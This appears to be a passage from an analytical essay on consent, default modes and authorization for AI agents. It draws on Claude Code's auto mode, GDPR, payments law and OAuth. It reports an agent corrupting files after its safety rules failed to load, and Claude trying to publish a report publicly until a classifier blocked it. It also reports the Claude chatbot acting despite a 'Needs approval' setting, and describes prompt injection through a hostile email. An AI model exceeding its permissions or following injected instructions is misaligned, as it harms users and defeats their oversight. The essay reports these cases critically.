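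In one case, a Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, and those rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with its dedicated reading tool. In auto mode, the agent was instructed to prefer terminal commands for reading and writing files, so the rules never loaded, even though the user hadn't changed them. The agent then corrupted a file, and the user found out days later, after the damage had spread to the backups.

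Yan chose incidents with detailed records and coded them alone, so the counts don't measure how common such problems are. Still, the incidents show that experienced developers can miss a change in behavior even when it undermines a limit they set themselves.

Users may find it even harder to notice when an agent asks fewer questions. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns. If a mode cut that to 1 percent, a user would see two fewer questions per hundred turns, and nothing on the screen would show where the agent would otherwise have asked.

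## What happens to consent when a mode is on by default or changes later?

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it called Claude Code's constant approval prompts "a safe default". In August, auto mode became the default on several plans. New sessions could then open in auto mode for people who had never decided to turn it on, unlike those who had enabled it in March.

### How auto mode became the default

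At the launch, two people had to act before anyone could use auto mode. An administrator had to approve it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, and the developer had to start Claude Code with a special flag and then select the mode. These steps disappeared over the following months:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 23–27 March | Anthropic releases auto mode as a research preview, at first only on the Team plan |
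| April | Anthropic drops the start-up flag |
| 18–22 May | Anthropic extends auto mode to the Pro plan |
| 27 May | Auto mode "no longer requires opt-in consent", in the words of Anthropic's changelog |
| 11 July | Developers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud no longer have to opt in |
| 14 August | New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| 28 September | New terminal and VS Code sessions start in it on every plan, from version 2.1.283 |
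| Late October | Anthropic schedules the same change for most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the August change: users approve nearly every prompt anyway, the classifier did better than people in Anthropic's safety tests, and agents can work longer without interruption. It also stopped charging subscribers for running the classifier.

People who had never set a starting mode saw a one-time notice at the top of a terminal session. People who had chosen a different starting mode might be asked once whether to switch, and they kept their setting if they declined. Nothing changed where an administrator had fixed the starting mode. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

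So Anthropic asked people who had recorded a preference and informed the rest. But someone who liked Manual mode had no reason to record that preference while Manual was the default.

Users who know how can easily return to Manual mode. Pressing Shift+Tab switches a terminal session to it, and a line in the user's settings file makes every new terminal session start there. The value can be `manual` or `default`, because Anthropic renamed the mode "Manual" in July but still accepts the old value, even though the mode is no longer the default. Administrators can choose a starting mode for the whole organization or turn auto mode off.

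On 29 September, Anthropic also made some sessions started by scripts open in auto mode, then moved them back to Manual on 16 October. Manual mode refuses any action that needs approval if nobody is there to answer the prompt, unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it.

### Did VS Code do the same with Autopilot?

Visual Studio Code 1.124, released in June, probably made Autopilot available to all users without making it their starting level. Techzine reported that the release "enables Autopilot by default for all users", but also mentioned a setting for each user's own default level. Neowin's *Microsoft releases Visual Studio Code 1.124 with smarter autonomous AI agents* uses similar words but describes Autopilot as a level that users can pick. "Enabled by default" can mean that a mode is available or that it is already on, so it is a poor phrase for telling users what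 has changed.

### Can a default count as consent?

Under the GDPR, turning a mode on by default can't establish consent. Consent requires a clear act, and under the *Planet49* ruling a pre-ticked box doesn't qualify. Continuing to use a service after a notice isn't consent either. If a mode included a data use that needed consent, people who had the mode on by default would not have consented to that use.

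Auto mode probably doesn't depend on consent as its legal basis. The classifier reads part of the conversation and the proposed action to run the service, so a provider could normally rely on its contract with the user or on legitimate interests. "Opt-in consent" in the changelog seems to mean agreement in the everyday sense.

A default is also weak evidence of authorization. In agency law, a representative's authority comes from what the client has communicated. If a developer types "fix the failing test" without noticing which mode they are in, they have communicated only the task. It would be hard to argue that they also told the agent to guess when the task was unclear.

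### What data protection by default adds

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to make sure that, by default, they process only the personal data necessary for each purpose. This covers how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can access it. The duty holds whichever lawful basis the controller uses, so it applies to many agent modes that the consent rule doesn't.

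It applies more to what an agent can read than to who approves its actions. In auto mode, Claude's file tools can read outside the project folder, but Claude Code asks the user the first time. One answer allows all such reads from then on. A company whose developers keep customer files on their laptops would struggle to show that an agent fixing a bug needs access to all of them. Users can also allow a single read, an option Anthropic added in September, or block outside reads in every later session.

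Article 25 also requires that personal data not become accessible by default to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. Anthropic describes an internal case that came close to this kind of exposure. Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it. An agent that could publish personal data this way without a check would be hard to reconcile with Article 25.

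The article binds controllers, while the GDPR's recitals only encourage software makers to build products that help controllers comply. A business that runs a coding agent on its customers' data is usually the controller. It can't defend a setting by saying the agent came that way, and it has to check the setting again when the provider changes the default.

### When does a change need a new yes?

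GDPR consent has no fixed expiry date. Under the EDPB's guidelines, how long it lasts depends on the context, the scope of the original consent and what the person expects. If the processing changes considerably, the original consent is no longer valid. The EDPB also recommends renewing consent at appropriate intervals.

If a company relied on consent to use data for one purpose, it normally needs new consent to use it for another. A company that relied on a contract or legitimate interests can use the data for a compatible purpose after considering factors such as how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person.

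An agent can start using data for a new purpose even if nobody changes a setting. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives the example of an agent that a company has authorized to read customer records in one system and write to a marketing platform in another. Once the agent starts moving data from one to the other, it is using customers' data in a way none of them agreed to.

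A change in behavior with no change in data use is different, and Claude Code's changelog has several:

- On 28 May, the agent began to reserve multiple-choice questions for decisions it "genuinely cannot make itself". The entry isn't limited to auto mode, so people who never left Manual mode may also have started to get fewer questions.
- On 1 July, some background agents began to upload finished code and open a draft pull request. Before that, they had stopped to ask.
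- On 14 July, the classifier moved to a newer model, so the reviewer changed as well as the agent.
- On 9 November, Pro and Max users who had saved Fable 5.1 as their model moved to the newer Fable 5.2 at once, though they could switch back.

None of these changes requires new consent under the GDPR if the data, purpose and controller stay the same. If the risk changes, the controller can be obliged to review its data protection impact assessment (a written analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing), but it doesn't have to ask the user anything.

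Under the EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive, a company that changes a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard must have a valid reason stated in the contract and must inform consumers clearly. If the change makes the service worse for a consumer in more than a minor way, the company must give notice in advance, and the consumer can cancel within 30 days without penalty. Consumers don't have this right to cancel if the company lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost.

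A free, permanent option to restore the old behavior therefore helps the company as well as the user. But the directive protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover many programmers. A slight drop in the number of questions the agent asks might also well count as a minor change.

### What switching off can't undo

Withdrawing consent and switching off a mode both work only for the future, but data protection law does more to address what has already happened. A controller that has to erase someone's data must also tell anyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. No similar rule applies to an agent's actions in general. If an agent has quoted a client the wrong price, its user can turn the agent off but still has to write to the client, with no guarantee that this will fix the mistake.

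Withdrawing consent can take time to have an effect. According to ITPro, an agent's access key may keep working for hours after someone revokes the underlying permission. Claude Code handles one version of this problem well. If the user leaves auto mode while the classifier is still checking an action, the harness normally discards the verdict and asks the user. Before version 2.1.251, however, if an administrator disabled auto mode, sessions already running in it stayed in it until they ended.

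Going back to Manual mode can also reduce review. Suppose a developer has created a rule that allows every Python command. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside so that the classifier can check the commands. When the developer returns to Manual mode, the rule takes effect again, and Python commands run without a prompt or a classifier check. About half of active terminal users had created some rule allowing shell commands by June 2026, and Anthropic says many of these rules were this broad. Someone who goes back to Manual mode for more control should also check their old rules.

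The right to withdraw consent suits tracking, where harm builds up over months and withdrawing early prevents some of it. It does little when an agent deletes a database in one step, so protection against irreversible actions has to come before the agent acts.

### When an administrator chooses

At work, the person using an agent often doesn't choose its starting mode. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Since 31 October, settings that Team and Enterprise administrators distribute through Anthropic's servers have taken effect without an approval prompt on the developer's computer.

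Employers can authorize an agent to work on their code without each employee's consent. But an employee may still have to explain a mistake that an agent made while using that employee's account.

In Claude Code, an administrator can set the mode a session starts in, but a developer can still switch that session to Manual mode. The administrator can also block the looser options. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* describes a similar setting that stops users of Copilot CLI and VS Code from automatically skipping approval prompts. This division makes sense because an employer has good reason to limit what an agent can do to its systems, but little reason to stop a careful employee from reviewing more of the agent's actions.

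### Should the provider choose a protective default?

Providers have to choose a starting mode, and the experiments with pre-ticked cookie boxes suggest that many people keep whatever they are given. The starting mode should therefore do little harm to someone who never changes it. Anthropic argues that this now means auto mode, because the classifier caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did.

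Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, argues against the default even though he is a satisfied user of the mode. He had already moved all of his work to auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting responsibility if it went wrong. He writes that since August the mode has been "no longer a choice but a starting point" and that it applies to people who never thought about it.

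Another reason for caution is that a default encouraging long runs may benefit Anthropic whether or not it benefits a particular user, because agents that run for hours use more of the service.

Some protective defaults apply even when the user explicitly consents to an action. By default, auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This restricts the user's choice, but the extra step takes little effort, and nobody can take back leaked code.

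The case for protective defaults is much weaker for the other half of auto mode, which makes the agent ask fewer clarifying questions. Blocking a dangerous command protects almost everyone, but how often an agent should ask questions depends on the person and the task, and asking fewer doesn't make the agent safer. Anthropic could have made the classifier the default without changing how often the agent asked questions until the user chose otherwise. It had already built a one-time prompt for people with a different starting mode, and it could have shown everyone a version with separate choices for approvals and clarifying questions.

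## How can a user authorize an agent without approving every step?

Even when users can set approvals and clarifying questions separately, those tired of approval prompts may have little choice but to let a model answer them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) looked for other designs. They reviewed 21 research papers and open-source systems that let each user set an agent's permissions. In May and June 2026, they also tried five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes.

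### How a wish becomes a rule

Michael and Roesner sort the systems by how they specify, derive and enforce permissions. Suppose a traveler wants an agent to give her passport number only to airlines:

1. **Specification:** She states the rule. Depending on the system, she types it in plain language, picks from options such as "always" and "never", or writes it in a structured format or as code.
2. **Derivation:** The system turns her input into a rule it can apply. It can use a menu choice as it stands, but it usually needs a language model to translate typed instructions. Five of the 21 systems never ask for a rule, and a model predicts one from the context instead.
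3. **Enforcement:** Ordinary code, a model or the traveler herself checks the agent's actions against the rule.

A mistake at any stage can spoil the result. If a model translates "airlines" into a list that omits the user's airline, the code will block a company the user meant to allow. Even when the rule is correct, an attacker may be able to trick a model that enforces it.

Twelve of the systems reduce the user's effort, eleven base their rules on formal methods, and twelve enforce their rules with ordinary code or by asking the user, but none does all three. People must be able to withdraw consent, and only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, so most would be a poor way to collect it.

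The commercial agents mostly asked users for approval often, and the main alternative was to have a model review actions. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they found no permissions to set, and the agent used Gmail without asking. Codex let users turn a reviewing model on or off, but only for all tools at once. In Claude Cowork, Michael and Roesner couldn't revoke an old session's access to a folder.

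These tests were small, and the products change quickly. The gap is narrower in coding tools such as Copilot CLI, which let users write precise rules for commands, but few people who want help with email and shopping would write rules like that.

### Approving an amount and a payee

Payments law offers two tested ways to authorize something in advance. The stricter one ties each approval to a single payment. Under the EU's payments directive, PSD2, a customer who pays online normally has to confirm the payment with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. That approval covers only a specific amount and payee, and the bank can't use it if either changes.

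This is about as specific as an authorization can be, but an agent would have to return to the user for every purchase. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers the British version of these rules poorly suited to agents that make several payments for a consumer, because lawmakers designed it for payments that people start themselves. The rules have exceptions. For example, a European bank can skip the second proof for online payments of up to 30 euros, until those payments reach a limit on their total value or number.

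Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU adopted the successor texts to PSD2 on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. PSD2 will still matter for a while because member states will have 21 months after the new directive enters into force to put it into national law, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

The UK's variable recurring payments let one approval cover many payments. Suppose a customer lets an app pay her grocer up to £80 at a time and £200 a month until the end of March. The app shows her these limits and lets her change them. Her bank shows them again, and she approves them once with strong authentication. The bank can then pay £62 at the app's request without asking her, but it must refuse a request for £95. She can cancel the arrangement at her bank, and the app must tell her about each payment.

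Under the industry standard, Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments* (2026), a customer can count as having explicitly consented to each payment if the payee is fixed and the amounts have clear limits. This is consent in the payments sense, but it also does well on the GDPR's tests for consent, because the request is specific, the customer sees it twice, and she can withdraw her consent. The bank enforces the limits, so she doesn't have to trust the app to do so.

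The fixed payee is a problem for agents that compare shops, because they don't know in advance which one they will pay. The cap limits how much the customer can lose, but the app could still spend £79 on the wrong groceries.

The UK government wants to give payment apps a new legal right to set up such arrangements with banks. Its *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, which closed on 6 October 2026, also asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorized payments need to change for AI agents.

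### Renewing an authorization

UK banks used to make customers who had connected an account to another company's app reauthenticate at least every 90 days. Bird & Bird's *The FCA sets out final rule changes to its strong customer authentication* notes that customers with accounts at several banks had to do this at each one. A trade association told the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that apps were losing around 20 to 40 percent of customers at the 90-day mark, according to Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement*.

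This evidence is weak because the association's members presumably wanted the rule gone, and the figure doesn't separate people who gave up at the login screen from people who no longer wanted the app. For the second group, the 90-day limit worked as intended by ending the app's access.

In *PS21/19* (2021), the FCA let banks stop requiring repeated authentication but required apps to reconfirm their customers' consent. According to FStech's *UK watchdog scraps 90-day reauthentication rule for Open Banking*, customers still need strong authentication when they first connect an account, and they must reconfirm their consent every three months. They reconfirm with the app rather than with each bank.

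The old rule combined verifying the user's identity with confirming that they still consented. An agent's provider could separate the two checks in the same way. When an authorization expires, the user could renew it with one tap instead of signing in again to every connected service.

### What Australia allowed companies to bundle

Under Australia's Consumer Data Right, people can have a bank or energy company share their data with an accredited business, such as a budgeting app. The original rules could require separate actions to let the app collect the data, use it and disclose it to someone else. People also had to select each type of data and how long the consent would last. The Australian Treasury's *CDR rules* (2024) argued that these steps tired consumers and gave them a "false choice", because the service couldn't work without particular selections.

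New rules took effect in November 2024. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) describes what changed:

- A business can ask for consent to collect, use and disclose data in a single action, if the requested service reasonably needs all three.
- It can present the necessary data, recipients and duration as one list, which the person accepts or refuses as a whole.
- It can't add consent to direct marketing or to de-identifying the data, or preselect either.

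A consent is "reasonably needed" if a reasonable and informed person would think so. It isn't enough that the business would find it useful.

Australia therefore moved from dividing consent by operation towards dividing it by purpose, as the GDPR does. Under the Australian test, the provider of an email agent could request a single consent for reading a thread and drafting the reply, but couldn't include training a model on the thread. It probably couldn't include having the agent ask fewer clarifying questions either, except in a mode for unattended work.

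The research behind the change only modestly supports it. The Data Standards Body's *Consent Review Research Report (Q3 2022, R1-3)* (2023) covers interviews, surveys and prototype tests with 290 people. Overall scores for empowerment, understanding and trust were 62 out of 100 for the existing screens and 55 for the simplified ones. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that they were probably due to chance, but a small study can miss a real decline. The scoring formula also caused part of the drop, because it rewarded active selection and the simplified screens had less of it.

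The researchers found support for combining collection and use. They called the evidence on preselecting the required data indeterminate, and many interviewees, when asked, said they wanted control over it. The government allowed preselection anyway. Its argument was reasonable, since a box that someone has to tick gives them no control, but the study doesn't show that people understood the shorter version equally well.

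### OAuth's scopes and detailed requests

Most agents that connect to an online account use OAuth, a standard that gives one application access to another without sharing the user's password. When someone connects an assistant to Gmail, the assistant sends them to Google with a list of the kinds of access it wants, called scopes. Google shows them the list and, if they agree, issues an access token that the assistant presents with each request. Google refuses any request that the token doesn't cover.

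The service enforces the scopes, so a confused agent can't exceed them, and the user can revoke access later. But scopes are often broad. Trojanowski argues in *User Consent Best Practices in the Age of AI Agents* that an agent that only labels emails shouldn't be able to send or delete them. In Gmail, however, the scope that lets an app label messages, `gmail.modify`, also lets it send them.

Trojanowski, who writes for a company that sells identity software, recommends that agents' access expire. Ideally, he says, users would also consent again for each transaction, though he acknowledges the risk of consent fatigue.

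An extension called Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023, lets an application describe exactly what it wants to do. An agent could request permission to transfer 54 euros to a named bakery, rather than request a general scope for payments. The bank can show those details to the user and issue a token that works only for that payment. This meets the test for specific consent much better than a scope does. However, the agent must already know the details, and a separate request for each purchase brings back the constant prompts.

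Neither method normally controls why an agent uses data. Participants in a December 2025 privacy hackathon in Dublin proposed software that would run on the user's device and block any request that the user's rules didn't allow. The rules would limit each agent by data, purpose and time. OpenAI (2026), which organized the event and published a report on it, doesn't endorse the proposals. The participants noted that no standard vocabulary for such rules exists yet. Even with one, software can detect that an agent has opened a calendar more easily than it can determine why.

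### Buying a cake with signed mandates

Google and more than 60 other organizations announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It is meant for purchases where the agent may not yet know the shop or the price. The protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorized. Suppose Nadia wants an agent to order a birthday cake while she is at work. In the protocol's first version, the purchase would go roughly like this:

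1. Nadia asks for a chocolate cake for twelve, delivered on Saturday, for at most 60 euros. The agent writes these conditions into an intent mandate with an expiry time.
2. Nadia checks the mandate and signs it with a cryptographic key on her phone.
3. The agent compares bakeries. One offers a suitable cake for 54 euros and signs the basket, which commits it to that cake at that price.
4. The agent checks the basket against the conditions and completes a cart mandate for Nadia. If she were present, she would look at the basket and sign it herself.
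5. The card network and bank receive a payment mandate, from which they can tell that an agent was involved and whether Nadia was present.
6. If Nadia disputes the charge, the signed records show what she authorized and what the bakery sold.

Like a variable recurring payment, the intent mandate has a spending limit and an end date, but it doesn't have to fix the payee. It also gives the bank and the bakery good evidence of what Nadia approved. But as with the contracts in *Orange România*, her signature doesn't prove that she read the text.

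The mandate can also omit something important. If a guest is allergic to nuts and Nadia forgot to mention it, the agent could order a hazelnut cake that meets every signed condition. A clarifying question might prevent this, but the mandate doesn't require the agent to ask one. It also doesn't govern what the agent tells the bakeries about Nadia while comparing them.

### Can a model approve for the user?

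Agency law suggests that a reviewing model can apply a user's authorization but can't create one. A manager might tell an assistant, "If the finance team is happy with the price, go ahead." If finance agrees, the assistant has authority to buy because the manager chose that procedure. Similarly, a user who knowingly turns on Claude Code's auto mode has arguably authorized the actions that its classifier lets through, as long as they fit the user's instructions. If the classifier wrongly classifies a database deletion as something the user wanted, its approval doesn't authorize the deletion.

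This argument depends on the user knowing about the reviewer. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for email drafts, but it created a draft without asking. The browser's log marked the request as not requiring approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. When they asked Claude why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt.

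That explanation is partly right, since a person who asks for a draft has authorized a draft. But a user who chooses "Needs approval" has also asked to see the action first, and a model's inference can't replace the user's review. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users couldn't insist on deciding for themselves without blocking the tool.

Predictions are an even weaker basis for authorization. A person's past behavior can help show what they have authorized. If Nadia has approved ten orders from the same bakery, her assistant has some reason to think an eleventh is fine. But the prediction model built by Wu and colleagues also uses the choices of people with similar preferences, and those people can't authorize anything for Nadia. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would only show what she would have said if asked, which isn't the same as her authorizing it.

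Neither method can produce GDPR consent, because an inference by software isn't a clear act by the person.

A provider could use predictions to suggest rules instead. The assistant might ask, "You've approved ten orders from this bakery. Allow orders of up to €60 there until 30 June?" If Nadia says yes, she has authorized those orders herself, within limits she can see. She also needs a way to withdraw that permission. Two of the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed update their rules from users' decisions but don't let users prevent or reverse the updates.

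### Forty actions, counted three ways

To compare the designs, suppose Nadia asks an assistant to organize her father's birthday lunch. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

| What the assistant does | Actions | Hard to undo? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads emails about dates, guests and diets | 14 | No |
| Checks her calendar | 6 | No |
| Looks at restaurant and bakery websites | 8 | No |
| Saves drafts and tentative calendar entries | 6 | No |
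| Sends invitations | 3 | Yes |
| Pays a restaurant deposit and orders the cake | 2 | Yes |
| Cancels an earlier booking | 1 | Yes |
| **Total** | **40** | **6** |

Nadia could approve each action, turn on one switch, or use a layered screen. The layered screen has seven choices at the start, and the assistant then asks only before the six actions that are hard to undo. If the choices last for 30 days, she doesn't have to repeat them for similar tasks within that time:

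| Design | Decisions at the start | Decisions during the task | Total for one task | Total for ten similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 0 | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| One switch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Layered screen | 7 | 6 | 13 | 67 |

The counts don't include clarifying questions. If two instructions were unclear and Nadia had chosen to be asked about them, she would also have two questions to answer.

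Fewer prompts may help people stay attentive, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the planted dangerous command even early in a session. So Nadia might approve a bad order on the second prompt. The layered screen would at least show her the six actions that matter without mixing them in with 34 harmless ones.

### What the layered screen could say

The screen for an invented company called Example Ltd might read as follows, with nothing selected in advance:

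> **Let Example Assistant work for you**
>
> Example Ltd runs this assistant.
>
> **What may it use?**
>
> ☐ Email: search and read my messages, and save drafts
>
> ☐ Calendar: see my events, and add or move them
>
> ☐ Shopping: look at websites and fill a basket
>
> If you choose Email, we also need your consent to this:
>
> ☐ I consent to Example Ltd processing information in my emails about my health, ethnic origin, politics, beliefs, union membership or sex life, so that the assistant can answer messages, arrange events and place orders for me.
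>
> **What should it do if your instructions are unclear?**
>
> ○ Ask me, even if the work has to wait
>
> ○ Guess and tell me afterwards. For example, it may invite the wrong Anna.
>
> **May we use the instructions you type to train future versions of this assistant?**
>
> ○ Yes
>
> ○ No
>
> The assistant works the same either way. We don't train on your emails, calendar or orders.
>
> **When should these permissions end?**
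>
> ○ When this task is done
>
> ○ In 30 days
>
> The assistant will always ask before it sends a message, spends money, cancels a booking or permanently deletes anything.
>
> You can change these choices or withdraw your consent at any time under "Assistant" in the menu. This won't recall messages or cancel orders.
>
> **Start** / **Not now**

Only the training question and the statement about sensitive information ask for GDPR consent. The other choices are authorizations, so the checklist for consent screens applies to them only by analogy. The two consent requests do fairly well:

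| Test | Training question | Statement about sensitive information |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Narrow enough to rule out advertising | Names three kinds of task |
| Separate purposes | Has its own question | Uncertain, because the three tasks could count as separate purposes |
| Separate from terms | Yes | Yes |
| No unnecessary condition | The assistant works the same after a "No" | Only the email feature depends on it |
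| Information | Names the company, the data and the right to withdraw | The same, but the screen would need more if data went abroad |
| Clear act | Requires a choice, and pressing Start isn't enough | Has an unticked box with an express statement |
| Proof | Depends on the company keeping a record | Depends on the company keeping a record |
| Withdrawal | Passes if the menu is as easy to use as this screen | Passes if the menu is as easy to use as this screen |

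If Nadia skips the training question, Example Ltd should treat that as a no. The cookie experiments suggest that few people would then agree to training, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid a screen like this.

Nadia's consent still doesn't cover other people's data. If she typed, "Tell everyone my brother is out of the hospital," Example Ltd would have to remove the health information or leave that instruction out of the training data.

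The promise to ask before sending a message is also harder to keep than it looks, because many calendar apps can automatically email a guest who is added to an event. Nadia has allowed the assistant to add events without asking, so its harness must detect when adding an event would also send a message.

Looking at websites carries a similar risk. The assistant could follow instructions in a hostile email and type private information into a website's search box, which would reveal it without sending a message or spending money. On a strict reading, the Spanish data protection authority's "rule of 2" would therefore require human supervision. Example Ltd could give the web searches to a separate model with no access to the mailbox, but that model wouldn't have the guests' dietary information unless something passed it on. The company has to make that design decision before Nadia presses Start,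 because she can't make it on a consent screen.
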